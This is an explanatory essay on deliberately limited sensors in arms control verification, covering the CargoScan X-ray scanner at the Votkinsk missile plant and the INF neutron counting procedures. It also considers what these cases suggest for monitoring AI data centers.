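# Deliberately limited sensors in arms control monitoring, and what they suggest for AI data centers

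## Why states agree to limit the sensors that watch them

Arms control treaties cap or ban certain weapons, and each party needs some way to check whether the others comply. This checking, called verification, depends heavily on instruments such as satellites, seismometers, cameras and radiation detectors. An instrument inside a rival's missile plant can pick up a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty, so states have sometimes agreed that a sensor will capture, store or report less than it could. Such a capability-limited sensor may take coarser pictures, run only at agreed times, or show a yes or no in place of a measurement.

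American inspectors used a deliberately limited X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of photographs taken by its surveillance aircraft. Researchers now propose similar limits for cameras, power meters and network equipment in AI data centers, where specialised chips train and run AI models.

The host is the state or company whose site the sensor watches, and the inspector is the state or body that does the watching. In a two-sided treaty, each state usually takes both roles in turn, which gives it a reason not to demand from the other side what it would refuse at home.

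### The bargain

For decades the superpowers avoided the problem by keeping each other's inspectors out. Washington and Moscow first discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). They settled in 1963 for a partial ban, which each side could check from outside with satellites and its own detectors. Each side also checked the 1972 missile agreements from outside. Then the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, brought inspectors onto missile bases, and START I added a 74-page protocol on inspections in 1991. By April 2026 the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia had expired without a replacement.

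In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states find inspectors so hard to accept. Arming is expensive, and two rivals who both held back could save money and keep the same balance of power. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they don't, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, and safe enough that the inspector does not gain too large a military advantage, and sometimes no arrangement meets both requirements.

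Coe and Vaynman put this into a bargaining model. Take first a deal in which the host admits no inspectors and the other side relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal that the host will honour exists only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance of catching a secret arms programme in a given period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, k is the programme's cost, and δ discounts the future. S is the value that the deal saves for both sides combined. W is what the host could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the most a cheat could lose, and the right side is what it could gain. Letting sensors in raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. In the model, more revealing monitoring also never improves the host's prospects in a war and never worsens the inspector's.

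Capability-limited sensors are meant to get around that last assumption, that a single quantity, the degree of openness, determines both the chance of detection and the host's military exposure. Coe and Vaynman grant that real states could bargain over openness, such as where inspectors go and with how much notice, but hold that in some disputes no degree of it would work. A limited sensor can help when the evidence of compliance is separate from the militarily useful information, because it can pass on the first and leave out the second. It helps very little when they are the same information. If a treaty caps the missiles in a region and the host mainly fears that its rival will learn where they are, a blurrier camera does not solve much, because counting the missiles also reveals their locations.

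The historical evidence fits the theory reasonably well. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings against Saddam Hussein's regime, not because it had weapons to hide. Older scholarship put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal only because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them is usually too revealing for the other side. That is plausible but hard to test, because hawks who object to weak monitoring and hosts that refuse strong monitoring tend to appear in the same negotiations.

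*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on tools such as small satellites and AI, argues that an instrument that improves monitoring may also improve espionage, and so may make agreement harder. A weaker sensor can therefore suit both sides. The host can accept it on the site, and the inspector learns more from it than from a better sensor that the host refuses.

Besides secrecy, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists cost, disruption at the monitored site, industrial competitiveness and reluctance to pass new laws as pressures on negotiators. A custom-built limited sensor may well add to the cost. Baker expects the secrecy constraint to carry over to AI, where monitoring must not expose so many industry or state secrets that governments refuse it. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on AI verification, accepts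 the nuclear comparison for methods but questions it as a guide to strategy. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, which may be missing in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

### Five places to put a limit

Intrusiveness is how much a measurement reveals beyond what the inspector needs to judge compliance. It depends on the inspector as well as the instrument. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring privacy by how much an inspector learns from a procedure, given a list of the details worth protecting and what the inspector already knew. Someone who already knows roughly what a crate weighs learns almost nothing from a rough scale. So a host that wants to set a limit has to guess what its rival already knows, and it may guess wrong.

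Negotiators can reduce intrusiveness at five points between the object and the inspector's files.

The earliest point at which a sensor can be limited is in what it can physically sense, such as its resolution, the energies it registers and its field of view. Through a frosted bathroom window, you can see that the light is on but not who is inside. Hosts have good reason to like a limit at this point, since information that never enters a device cannot leak out of it. New START, the 2010 American-Russian treaty, allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

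States also agree on where and when an instrument may operate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. At plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, its inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice but only with limited frequency, and the agreed activities inside aim to detect diversion of nuclear material while protecting the enrichment technology. Such rules are a form of managed access, under which a host may shroud objects, restrict movement or escort visitors during an inspection while still showing that it complies. The UK government (2010) describes managed access as a procedure for admitting people without security clearance to sensitive places.

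A limit can also apply to what the device stores. A baby monitor, for example, plays sounds from the nursery without recording them. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the strict form of this rule, which is that no component may hold anything sensitive after the system is off.

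A device can also sense everything and withhold most of it in processing. A scanner at the door of a bar can read the date of birth on an identity card and show the doorman only a green or a red light. In arms control the equivalent is an information barrier, hardware and software that processes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed result. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, counts procedures as part of the barrier too, since a careless inspection routine can leak secrets as easily as a circuit can. Usually the agreed result is whether a measurement exceeds a threshold. The mass of plutonium in a container may be secret, for example, but the parties can agree to let the device light a lamp if it is above a set amount. A device that outputs only such a judgment is a verdict-only sensor. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge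 that a barrier that protects the host's secrets well also withholds from the inspector most of what could confirm the host's declaration.

The fifth point is who operates the instrument and who holds the data. A tenant may read the gas meter and phone the number in so that nobody from the gas company enters the flat. Similarly, a plant's own staff collect, handle and package the IAEA's samples in hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control. An inspector directs them.

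A treaty can combine several of these limits, but some are easier for the host to check than others. A camera with a coarse lens can't take a detailed picture whatever its software does, but one that uses software to blur a sharp picture is safe only if the software works as its maker claims. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that looking at a simple device or X-raying it may be enough to establish trust, while programmable parts need other kinds of proof.

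### What the inspector gives up

Any limit on a sensor may make the inspector's monitoring less reliable, which can be measured in two ways. Detection probability is the chance that monitoring flags a violation, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it flags lawful activity.

When the IAEA checks a sample of items, it splits detection into two steps. Inspectors first have to select an item from which material is missing, and their measurement then has to show that the material is missing. Restrictions on where and when inspectors may go reduce the chance of selecting such an item, while a coarser instrument or a stricter information barrier reduces the chance of recognising that material is missing. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the case. It usually fixes the false alarm probability in advance at about 1 percent, so that staff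 do not spend time on innocent discrepancies.

Readings vary among lawful items and among unlawful ones. Where the two ranges overlap, setting the threshold to catch more violations also flags more lawful items. Blurring a measurement tends to widen the overlap, and measuring for longer or taking a larger sample can narrow it again.

Between rival states, a false alarm can amount to an accusation. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to settle the matter. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that compliance disputes become much harder to resolve once they are public. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms, since its signals can miss an arms programme but never indicate one that does not exist.

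### Who had the device last

A device's limits protect the host only if they are real. Host assurance, which the warhead literature calls certification, is the host's confidence that a device has no hidden function, such as recording to a spare memory chip or transmitting by radio. Authentication is the inspector's confidence that the device works as agreed and that its readings are genuine. (In computer security, the word usually means checking a user's identity.) Brotz combines the two into one test, that the device must do everything the parties agreed on and nothing more.

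The two aims hardly conflict at the design stage. MacArthur and colleagues list design principles for each, and the lists are nearly the same. Both include simple circuits, complete documentation and parts that both sides can inspect, since neither side will accept a component it cannot examine. The aims start to conflict when someone has to take the finished device away.

The inspector and the host each want to be the last to examine a detector in private, and only one of them can be. If the inspector builds the detector and ships it to the host, the host will want to examine it in private before letting it near a warhead. The inspector then cannot be sure that it is still the detector it sent. If the inspector takes it back for a private check, the host loses the assurance it had just gained. Buying an ordinary commercial instrument does not help, because under Brotz's rule a device counts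 as supplied by the last party to have sole control of it.

Vavrek and colleagues wrote malicious code to show what a dishonest host might do with its time alone. The code duplicates a random 10 percent of the gamma rays that a detector registers, but only during inspection hours. The host could then present a weapon with a tenth of its radioactive material removed, and the reading would come out about right. By repeating this over many weapons, the host could build up a secret stock of the material. The code sits in a general-purpose software library, so inspectors who checked only the analysis program would find nothing wrong.

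Seals are the traditional defence. NTI's *Resource Collection* explains that a seal only has to leave a permanent, unambiguous record that someone got in, and need not keep anyone out. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a determined state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. That assumption is pessimistic but reasonable for a host that has warheads to hide and a national laboratory to help it.

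The arrangement favors the host, which demands total confidence that no secret escapes and usually has the device in its own building. The inspector asks only for what the literature calls "appropriate" confidence in the readings. But the inspector can veto the equipment, and under a reciprocal treaty each state is both host and inspector, so the imbalance is a little smaller than it looks.

MacArthur and colleagues suggest a procedure that gives both sides part of what they want. The parties develop the device jointly and make several copies, all of which the host examines. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and pull apart. A host that has altered one copy cannot know whether it will end up in the inspector's laboratory, and the host has still examined the copy that goes near the warhead. The procedure works only if both sides keep an unbroken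 watch over the chosen copies, which MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge could become cumbersome and expensive.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supply the program that runs on it. Vavrek and colleagues instead test the whole device for tampering. The inspector runs a secret random sequence of settings before handing the detector over, runs the same sequence after getting it back, and compares the results. In their demonstration, the comparison exposed both kinds of tampering they tried, though the attacks were fairly simple and the inspector still has to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm.

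None of this yet gives both sides full assurance about a modern digital device. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can currently inspect digital hardware completely if its features are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, and it proposes an analog information barrier partly for that reason. The difficulty also affected the Trilateral Initiative, an effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA between 1996 and 2002 to place surplus weapons material under international monitoring. The initiative lost political momentum before it had settled how to authenticate its equipment.

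## The X-ray scanner at the Votkinsk missile plant

Nearly a decade before the Trilateral Initiative, the INF Treaty's negotiators had to agree on a device for the gate of one factory, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant near the Ural Mountains. The plant was closed to foreigners when the Americans chose it for continuous monitoring, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. It had made the SS-20, a two-stage missile that the treaty banned, and it still made the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the treaty did not restrict. The missiles left by rail in launch canisters, the closed tubes they would be fired from. American inspectors at the gate had to establish that each canister held an SS-25, usually without seeing inside.

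### Two missiles that looked alike

The SS-25 was essentially a variation of the SS-20, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* put it in March 1990. The treaty's negotiators had accepted some resemblance. Under Article VI, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) printed the day after the signing, a state could go on building a permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. (A stage is a section of a missile with its own motor.)

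Both governments declared the dimensions of the missiles they were giving up. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, lists the SS-20 as 16.49 metres long with its front section. Its first stage was 8.58 metres long and 1.79 metres across, its second stage 4.60 metres long and 1.47 metres across, and its canister 19.32 metres long and 2.14 metres across. The SS-25 has no entry, since the treaty did not limit it. The Soviet Union also declared 36 SS-20s at Votkinsk "in various stages of manufacture", so it was reasonable to worry that one might leave the plant labelled as something else.

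Inspectors could not tell which missile a canister held by measuring its outside, because a canister large enough for an SS-25 could also hold the smaller SS-20. The treaty's inspection protocol gave the Americans two ways to look inside. They could have canisters opened up to eight times each calendar year, and they could use an imaging device on every canister that the plant declared to hold a missile. (At missile bases, inspectors used portable neutron detectors to distinguish the two missiles.) Each opening gave a good view, but whether eight would catch a hidden SS-20 depended on how many missiles left the plant. The imaging device was meant to check the canisters that weren't opened.

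### What CargoScan could record

The Americans called their device CargoScan. It worked much like an airport baggage scanner built for a railcar. A source on one side of the track sent a thin, upright fan of X-rays through the car to detectors on the other side. As a cable pulled the car past, each set of readings added one vertical line to the picture.

The two governments signed the rules for the machine in Geneva on December 21, 1989. The rules are in Annex V of the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, and they specify even the energies of the X-rays. The source was a linear accelerator, which produces X-rays by firing fast electrons at a metal target. Its X-rays could reach 9 million electronvolts, about a hundred times the energy used in dentistry. According to the annex's table, nearly four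 fifths of them had less than 2 million electronvolts, and only about 1 percent had more than 6 million. Each pulse lasted 4.2 microseconds, and its length, strength and mix of energies had to stay within 20 percent of the agreed values. The full-strength part of the beam could be no more than 1.0 centimetre wide where it met the near wall of the railcar. The source and the detectors had to stay fixed during a scan, so the inspectors saw the missile from only one angle. Pictures from several angles would have let them work out its structure in depth.

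Some of the settings depended on the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 60 cycles a second (hertz) in the United States and 50 in Russia. The first four rows of this table come from the annex, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | 60-hertz power | 50-hertz power |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray pulses per second | 60 | 50 |
| Highest average dose rate, one metre from the source | 780 rads per minute | 670 rads per minute |
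| Speed of the railcar, plus or minus 20 percent | 18 cm per second | 15 cm per second |
| Pulses for each pixel | 3 | 3 |
| Distance the car moves during one pixel, at the stated speed | 9.0 mm | 9.0 mm |
| The same, at the slowest permitted speed | 7.2 mm | 7.2 mm |

At 60 pulses a second and three pulses to a pixel, the machine recorded 20 pixels a second, so a car moving at 18 centimetres a second advanced 9 millimetres per pixel. The annex puts the nominal resolution along the car at 7.2 millimetres, which is the advance per pixel at the slowest permitted speed, 14.4 centimetres a second. The same match appears at 50 hertz. The memorandum doesn't show how the 7.2 was derived, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The minimum speed therefore also limited the detail in the image. At 9 centimetres a second, each pixel would have covered only 4.5 millimetres of missile. Slowing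 the car would not have sharpened the image indefinitely, because detail also depends on the width of the detectors, for which the annex gives no figure.

Limiting the pulses to three per pixel also hid fainter differences in density inside the motor, which more pulses would have revealed by averaging out more of the noise.

The rules also limited the Americans to scanning the missile's second stage, presumably because the SS-25 and SS-20 had the first stage in common. The scan covered the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the stage, plus 25 centimetres before it and 7 centimetres after it, 339 centimetres in all. Within that length, the inspectors received only two strips of the image, one along the top of the canister and one along the bottom. Everything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line had to be left out.

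The two strips were enough to measure the motor's diameter and length. They showed the top and bottom edges of the casing, which gave the diameter. They also had to contain four points, two at each end of the stage, where the rounded ends of the casing crossed the 69.5-centimetre lines. The distance between the ends gave the length. The strips left out the middle of the motor, where X-rays would have passed through the most fuel and shown the shape of any cavity. That shape largely governs how a solid-fuel motor burns, so it would have been valuable to a rival's missile designers but of little use to a treaty inspector. If the SS-25's canister was about as big as the SS-20's, the agreed strips covered roughly 6 percent of its side view.

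The limits did little to hinder the inspectors, because the second stage's outer dimensions were enough to tell the two missiles apart. This was a favourable case for a capability-limited sensor.

The treaty gave the Soviet Union a matching right to monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made stages for the American Pershing II missile. Soviet inspectors could look at and measure every missile stage above a certain size that left the plant, and in return they installed no scanner. They could still choose to install one on nine months' notice, but the annex required its resolution to be "not better than 10.0 millimeters". The Soviet Union thus accepted a coarser scanner at Magna than the one it allowed at Votkinsk, though its inspectors could see more of the missile stages.

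### How the Soviet side could check the machine

The Soviet side, as host, had to satisfy itself that CargoScan did only what the annex described. The memorandum's general rule applied if anyone established, at any time from delivery to operation, that a piece of equipment "can perform, or does perform" functions unconnected with the treaty's inspection requirements. The Americans then could not install the equipment, or had to stop using it, and had to take it out of the country. An unused capability was enough to disqualify a device.

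Read literally, that test would exclude any general-purpose computer. Yet the agreed list for the Votkinsk gate includes an IBM industrial computer, several magnetic tape drives and a fax machine, each by make and model. In practice, the governments evidently took the rule to allow whatever was on the list. A replacement for a listed item needed a similar purpose, similar characteristics and the agreement of both sides.

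The Soviet side also had many chances to inspect what the Americans brought in. Ten days before each delivery, the Americans had to hand over an inventory listing the weight and size of every pallet and the planned location of each major item. Soviet officials examined the cargo. If they did so at the point of entry, both sides resealed it and checked the seals together at the plant. The Americans had to supply drawings and manuals and discuss them before starting the related work, and Soviet staff could watch the installation, testing and operation. Smaller equipment was also restricted. The cameras at the gate had a fixed field of view that both sides agreed on, and the radios for patrols along the fence could contain no parts that would let them work on a second frequency.

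Once the equipment was in place, the Soviet side could not interfere with it. American inspectors ran the scanner, moved the railcar and turned the beam on and off. The inspectors were therefore the last party with sole control of the device, and to compensate, the annex let the Soviet side watch the X-rays themselves.

The Americans could not switch the source on, even for a test, without telling the Soviet side first. Soviet staff could measure the power of the beam with their own instruments and confirm when it started and stopped. They fixed markers to the outside of the railcar to show where the scan had to begin and end. Timing the beam also let them check the level of detail in the picture. A car at the agreed 18 centimetres a second takes about 19 seconds to cover the 339 centimetres between the markers. If the beam stayed on for half a minute, the car was moving too slowly and the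 picture was more detailed than the annex allowed.

To check which parts of the missile the beam reached, the Soviet side hung small radiation detectors on the side of the car that faced the source, some inside the permitted area and some outside it. The two governments had not settled on a type of detector, and the memorandum gave them three months after installation to compare ionization chambers, which measure the electric charge that radiation releases in a gas, with thermoluminescent sensors, which store some of the radiation's energy and release it as light when heated. Both sides kept the detectors in a tamper-resistant container under joint control, confirmed before each scan that they read zero, and tested two chosen at random by exposing them to a known dose. The Soviet side could also shield everything outside the permitted area from the radiation.

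These precautions mattered because the machine could physically image more of the missile. Its beam fanned out at an angle of 28.5 degrees. At the middle of a standard-width railcar, at least 4.5 metres from the source, the fan would be about 2.3 metres tall, enough to cover the full height of a canister the size of the SS-20's. The centre of the motor stayed out of the picture because of the height of the detectors, which the inspectors set from Soviet data and Soviet staff confirmed, and any shielding the Soviet side added. Different settings or shielding would have allowed a wider view. According to *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995), an X-ray system at the port of Tacoma in Washington State was a direct descendant of the Votkinsk scanner, and its operators used it on some 2,676 cargoes in a three-month test.

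If a scan covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it from the machine's memory in front of Soviet staff and scan again. Erasure was probably the weakest protection in the annex, because a host watching it can't easily tell whether a copy survives on a disk or tape.

The inspectors stored the permitted images permanently at the gate and printed two paper copies, which an inspector and a Soviet escort both signed. The copies went into a monthly report, and each side kept one. Because both governments had the same signed record, neither could easily alter an image later. The Los Alamos rule against stored secrets was unnecessary here so long as the agreed strips contained nothing sensitive.

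The inspectors also accepted a time limit on repairs, which had nothing to do with secrecy. If the scanner broke down and they could not fix it within four hours, the missile could leave unscanned, unless the Soviet side or an event outside anyone's control had caused the fault. The exception for Soviet-caused faults removed the obvious incentive for sabotage, but inspectors would still have had to show who was to blame.

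### The railcar that left unscanned

Building the scanner took most of two years. According to the official American history of the inspections, Soviet engineers laid the foundation, built a rail spur and put up a shielding wall during the treaty's first year. In June 1989 the Soviet side still had to approve the technical documents, equipment and operating procedures. The main modules were in place by mid-November. After the signing in December, the X-ray source was installed in January 1990, and American experts tested it and declared the machine ready.

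Soviet officials disagreed. According to the official history, in late February they raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point, citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but the Soviet officials did not accept his answers.

On March 1 the plant announced that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. The inspectors made their usual visual checks and hand measurements, and then Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet side would not move the car to the scanner. Both sides agreed to put the car in a heated inspection building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while officials in Washington and Moscow conferred.

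It stayed there for eight days. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, describes the wait in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). He writes that the two soldiers who accompanied each missile carried rifles but put them on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around. He also writes that the soldiers never pointed the rifles at anyone, although two newspaper columnists had claimed that Soviet guards drew pistols on the Americans. The plant owed the Soviet Defense Ministry fines for late delivery. Soviet staff told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would contribute.

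On Friday, March 9, Soviet officials announced that the car would leave that evening and other missiles would follow, all without scans. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States a right under the treaty. He ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, as the inspection protocol allowed, and they did. Lifflander recalls the inspectors shining flashlights along the missile and counting three stages, which pointed to an SS-25. The railcar then left, and two more cars with missiles left the same day after only a hand inspection. Lifflander and the official history both date the departures to Friday, but the Los Angeles Times, citing American officials and unnamed sources, put them on Saturday.

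Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times called the dispute narrow and technical but reported that the protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. A week earlier, the public had learned that East Germany secretly held 24 Soviet missiles of a type the treaty covered, and the Bush administration feared that opponents would use both episodes against further arms agreements.

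The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the treaty's joint commission, led the American team, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry led the Soviet team. The teams spent five days reviewing the machine and its procedures and agreed on technical and operational changes. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles. Lifflander writes that Washington eventually classed the affair as an "ambiguity" and not a violation. The inspection protocol uses the same word for questions that inspectors cannot settle on the spot.

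Because the negotiation took so long, the Americans had no scanner from the summer of 1988 until late March 1990 and could rely only on outside measurements and the eight openings a year. If both sides had accepted a cruder device in 1988, it might have given the Americans more confidence over the whole period than CargoScan did.

### Secrecy, safety or delay

The surviving accounts of the Soviet objection differ. The official history lists concerns about tape storage, joint procedures and X-ray safety. The Los Angeles Times reported a Soviet complaint that some technical features did not match the description in the memorandum, and said the Soviets mainly wanted to ensure that the machine did not photograph more of the missile than its dimensions required. Lifflander remembers unease about the machine's operating parameters, what the X-rays might do to the solid fuel, and the design details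 they might reveal. All three accounts come from the American side, and Lifflander was writing 25 years later. The newspaper also reported that the governments had signed the memorandum more than a year earlier, but they had signed it less than three months before.

The figures in the annex give little reason to fear that the X-rays would harm the fuel. At the 60-hertz settings, the highest permitted dose rate was 780 rads a minute at one metre, which falls to about 87 rads a minute at the wall of the railcar, three metres from the source. (A rad is a hundredth of a joule of absorbed radiation per kilogram.) Any one point on the wall crossed the beam in about a tenth of a second and absorbed roughly 0.13 rad, enough to warm a material by about a millionth of a degree. The fuel, further away and inside a canister, would have received less. The Soviet side may not have trusted the American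 figures, but it had the right to measure the beam itself.

The concern for people's safety was reasonable, because a person standing in the beam one metre from the source could have received a fatal dose in about a minute, and two soldiers travelled with every missile. Procedures for clearing the area would have been worth arguing over, but settling them would not have required a foreign minister, and safety concerns do not explain the question about tape.

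Secrecy explains more of the evidence. A paper print of two strips holds only the detail printed on it, while a tape holds the full digital data, which someone could copy, take home and process again to draw out faint detail. The official history does not record what troubled the Soviet officials about tape, so this is an inference. It fits their behavior on March 9, when they let the Americans look along the whole missile with flashlights but would not let them X-ray it. A host trying to hide an SS-20 would have done the opposite. The Soviet officials seem to have been protecting the inside of the motor.

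Deliberate delay is harder to see in the dispute. Every day the railcar waited added to the plant's fines, and the Soviet side could have ended the wait by agreeing to a scan. Five days of expert talks got the machine running, which would be surprising if the Soviet side had wanted to keep it off for good. Pressure to deliver may explain why three missiles left at once on March 9, but it doesn't explain the original objection. The Soviet side had already gained from the slow approval process, since the plant shipped missiles unscanned for well over a year. But the official history also describes American equipment still to be shipped and tested in mid-1989, so that delay had more than one cause.

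The memorandum's wording left room for the dispute. The inspectors could begin installing and using their equipment once both sides had signed a joint inventory of it, which supported Peterson. But a host could stop any equipment once it was "established" that the equipment had an improper function, and the drafters did not specify who had to establish this. The parties also left some work unfinished in December. They still had to test the radiation detectors that would mark the edge of the scanned area and, when the machine was installed, agree on objective criteria for judging whether it was working properly. The drafters had specified the sensor in detail, including the length of a pulse, but had not named anyone to certify that the machine as built matched the specification.

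None of the three accounts describes the changes that the experts agreed on at Votkinsk. The official history states only that the changes met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to operate within the memorandum's limits, so it is unclear whether the Americans gave up tape storage, added shielding, changed the operating routine or merely documented it better. If they gave up tape, the dispute was mainly about what the inspector could keep, and if they added shielding, mainly about what the sensor could detect. It is also unclear which type of radiation detector the two sides chose, and whether the opening on March 9 counted against that year's eight openings. The monthly inspection reports would help show how the limits worked afterwards, because inspectors had to record every scan that went outside the agreed area and every failed scan that let a missile leave.

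## Neutron detectors in missile inspections

CargoScan covered only the missiles that left Votkinsk. An SS-20 that the Soviet Union had already deployed could still be placed in an SS-25 canister at a missile base. During the INF negotiations, the Soviet side said it planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter of the official American history. American negotiators argued that once the two missiles were in canisters on their launchers, they differed only in the number of nuclear warheads they carried, three on the SS-20 and one on the SS-25.

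After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming out of a canister. The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons continuously, and many pass through the missile's nose and the canister wall, so three warheads produce a different pattern outside than one does. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components. The treaty required both sides to destroy missiles but let them remove the nuclear devices first, and it did not restrict the SS-25 at all. The Soviet Union was therefore keeping the warheads that the Americans wanted to measure, so it had good reason to limit what they learned.

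### A counter that ignores energy

Sandia designed the detector in the late 1980s. Annex IV of the 1989 memorandum, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, lists the whole kit: two neutron detectors, two electronic counters, a calibration source (a small neutron emitter of known strength), a measuring grid on an aluminium frame, a tripod, three programmable calculators and ten plastic bags for weather protection.

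The detectors' design removed much of the sensitive information. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body that settled technical questions under START, later described the American detectors as containing helium-3 and polyethylene. Helium-3 gas produces an electrical pulse when it captures a slow neutron. Neutrons from a warhead are fast, so the polyethylene first slows them down, which erases most of the information about their original energy. The detector therefore counts the neutrons that arrive but does not show what kind of source they came from. An instrument that recorded gamma rays by energy would have revealed far more, since particular isotopes emit gamma rays at particular energies.

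The two governments also allowed inspectors to use the detector only on a canister for a missile type outside the treaty, and only if the host had declared that the canister contained such a missile.

### Benchmark readings

A neutron count means little unless the inspectors know the normal count for an SS-25. The Soviet side therefore had to present nine SS-20 canisters and nine SS-25 canisters. The Americans chose two of each to measure, so the Soviet side could not simply prepare one special missile.

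Each canister lay horizontally, and the detector was placed on a horizontal plane no more than half a metre below it. The plane was centred under the joint between the canister's front cover and its body, close to where the neutron flux was highest. It was four metres square with a grid line every half metre, which made 81 crossing points. Parts of the launchers blocked some of the points, leaving 57 accessible under both missiles. The two sides could agree on up to 24 more while they worked, for a total of up to 81. They also measured nine points along the top of the canister and seven up its left side, for a maximum of 97 points per missile.

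They took two readings at each point. If the higher reading exceeded the lower by more than 30 percent, they took a third, and if the third agreed with neither, they recalibrated the detector. The benchmark for each point was the average for the two missiles of that type. Afterwards, the Soviets opened one SS-20 canister and one SS-25 canister, both chosen by the Americans, so that the Americans could see that each held the right missile.

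The Soviet Union revealed the most at this stage. The team could bring portable computers and a program for drawing contour maps, which were not on the list for later inspections. Both sides kept a signed copy of the results, which would have shown roughly where the warheads sat and how strongly they emitted neutrons. The results would not have explained the strength of the emissions, because a warhead's neutron output depends on the amount of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and the materials around it, and a neutron count alone cannot separate these factors.

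*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* dates the benchmark trip to the summer of 1989, several months before the two governments signed the memorandum, so they seem to have written down a procedure they had already carried out. The chapter describes an American team taking the readings and Soviet escorts confirming them, whereas under the annex the host takes the readings and the inspectors may watch.

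### Fifty percent either way

At a later inspection the Americans calibrated the detector and chose up to ten of the grid points common to both missiles, plus up to four points along the top of the canister. If every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark for that point, both sides accepted that the treaty did not cover the missile.

Time probably mattered as much as secrecy in limiting the measurements to 14 of the 97 points. Under START each count took 150 seconds. If the INF counts took as long, two readings at each of the 14 points would take 70 minutes per canister, and nine canisters would take ten and a half hours with one detector. Two readings at all 97 points would take about eight hours for a single canister, and the whole inspection could last no more than 24 hours.

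The band was wide, but the difference it had to detect was also large. If every warhead emitted the same number of neutrons from the same spot, an SS-20 would read three times the SS-25 benchmark, or 200 percent above it. For an SS-20 to pass, each of its warheads would have to emit between a sixth and a half as many neutrons as the SS-25's single warhead. The readings on the two SS-20s served to rule out that possibility. The parties could use the benchmark only if the two missile types differed "sufficiently" in both the level and the pattern of neutrons, but they gave no figure for how much was sufficient.

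If a reading fell outside the band at even one point, the host had to open the canister and show the inspectors that the missile inside was not a banned one. Nobody had to allege a violation or argue over whether the discrepancy was serious. This was a sensible way to handle false alarms, which a test with 14 points can easily produce. If a lawful SS-25 had a 1 percent chance of falling outside the band at each point, and the points were independent, about 13 percent of lawful missiles would fail at one or more points. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together. The official history explains the rule but mentions no case in which a reading triggered it.

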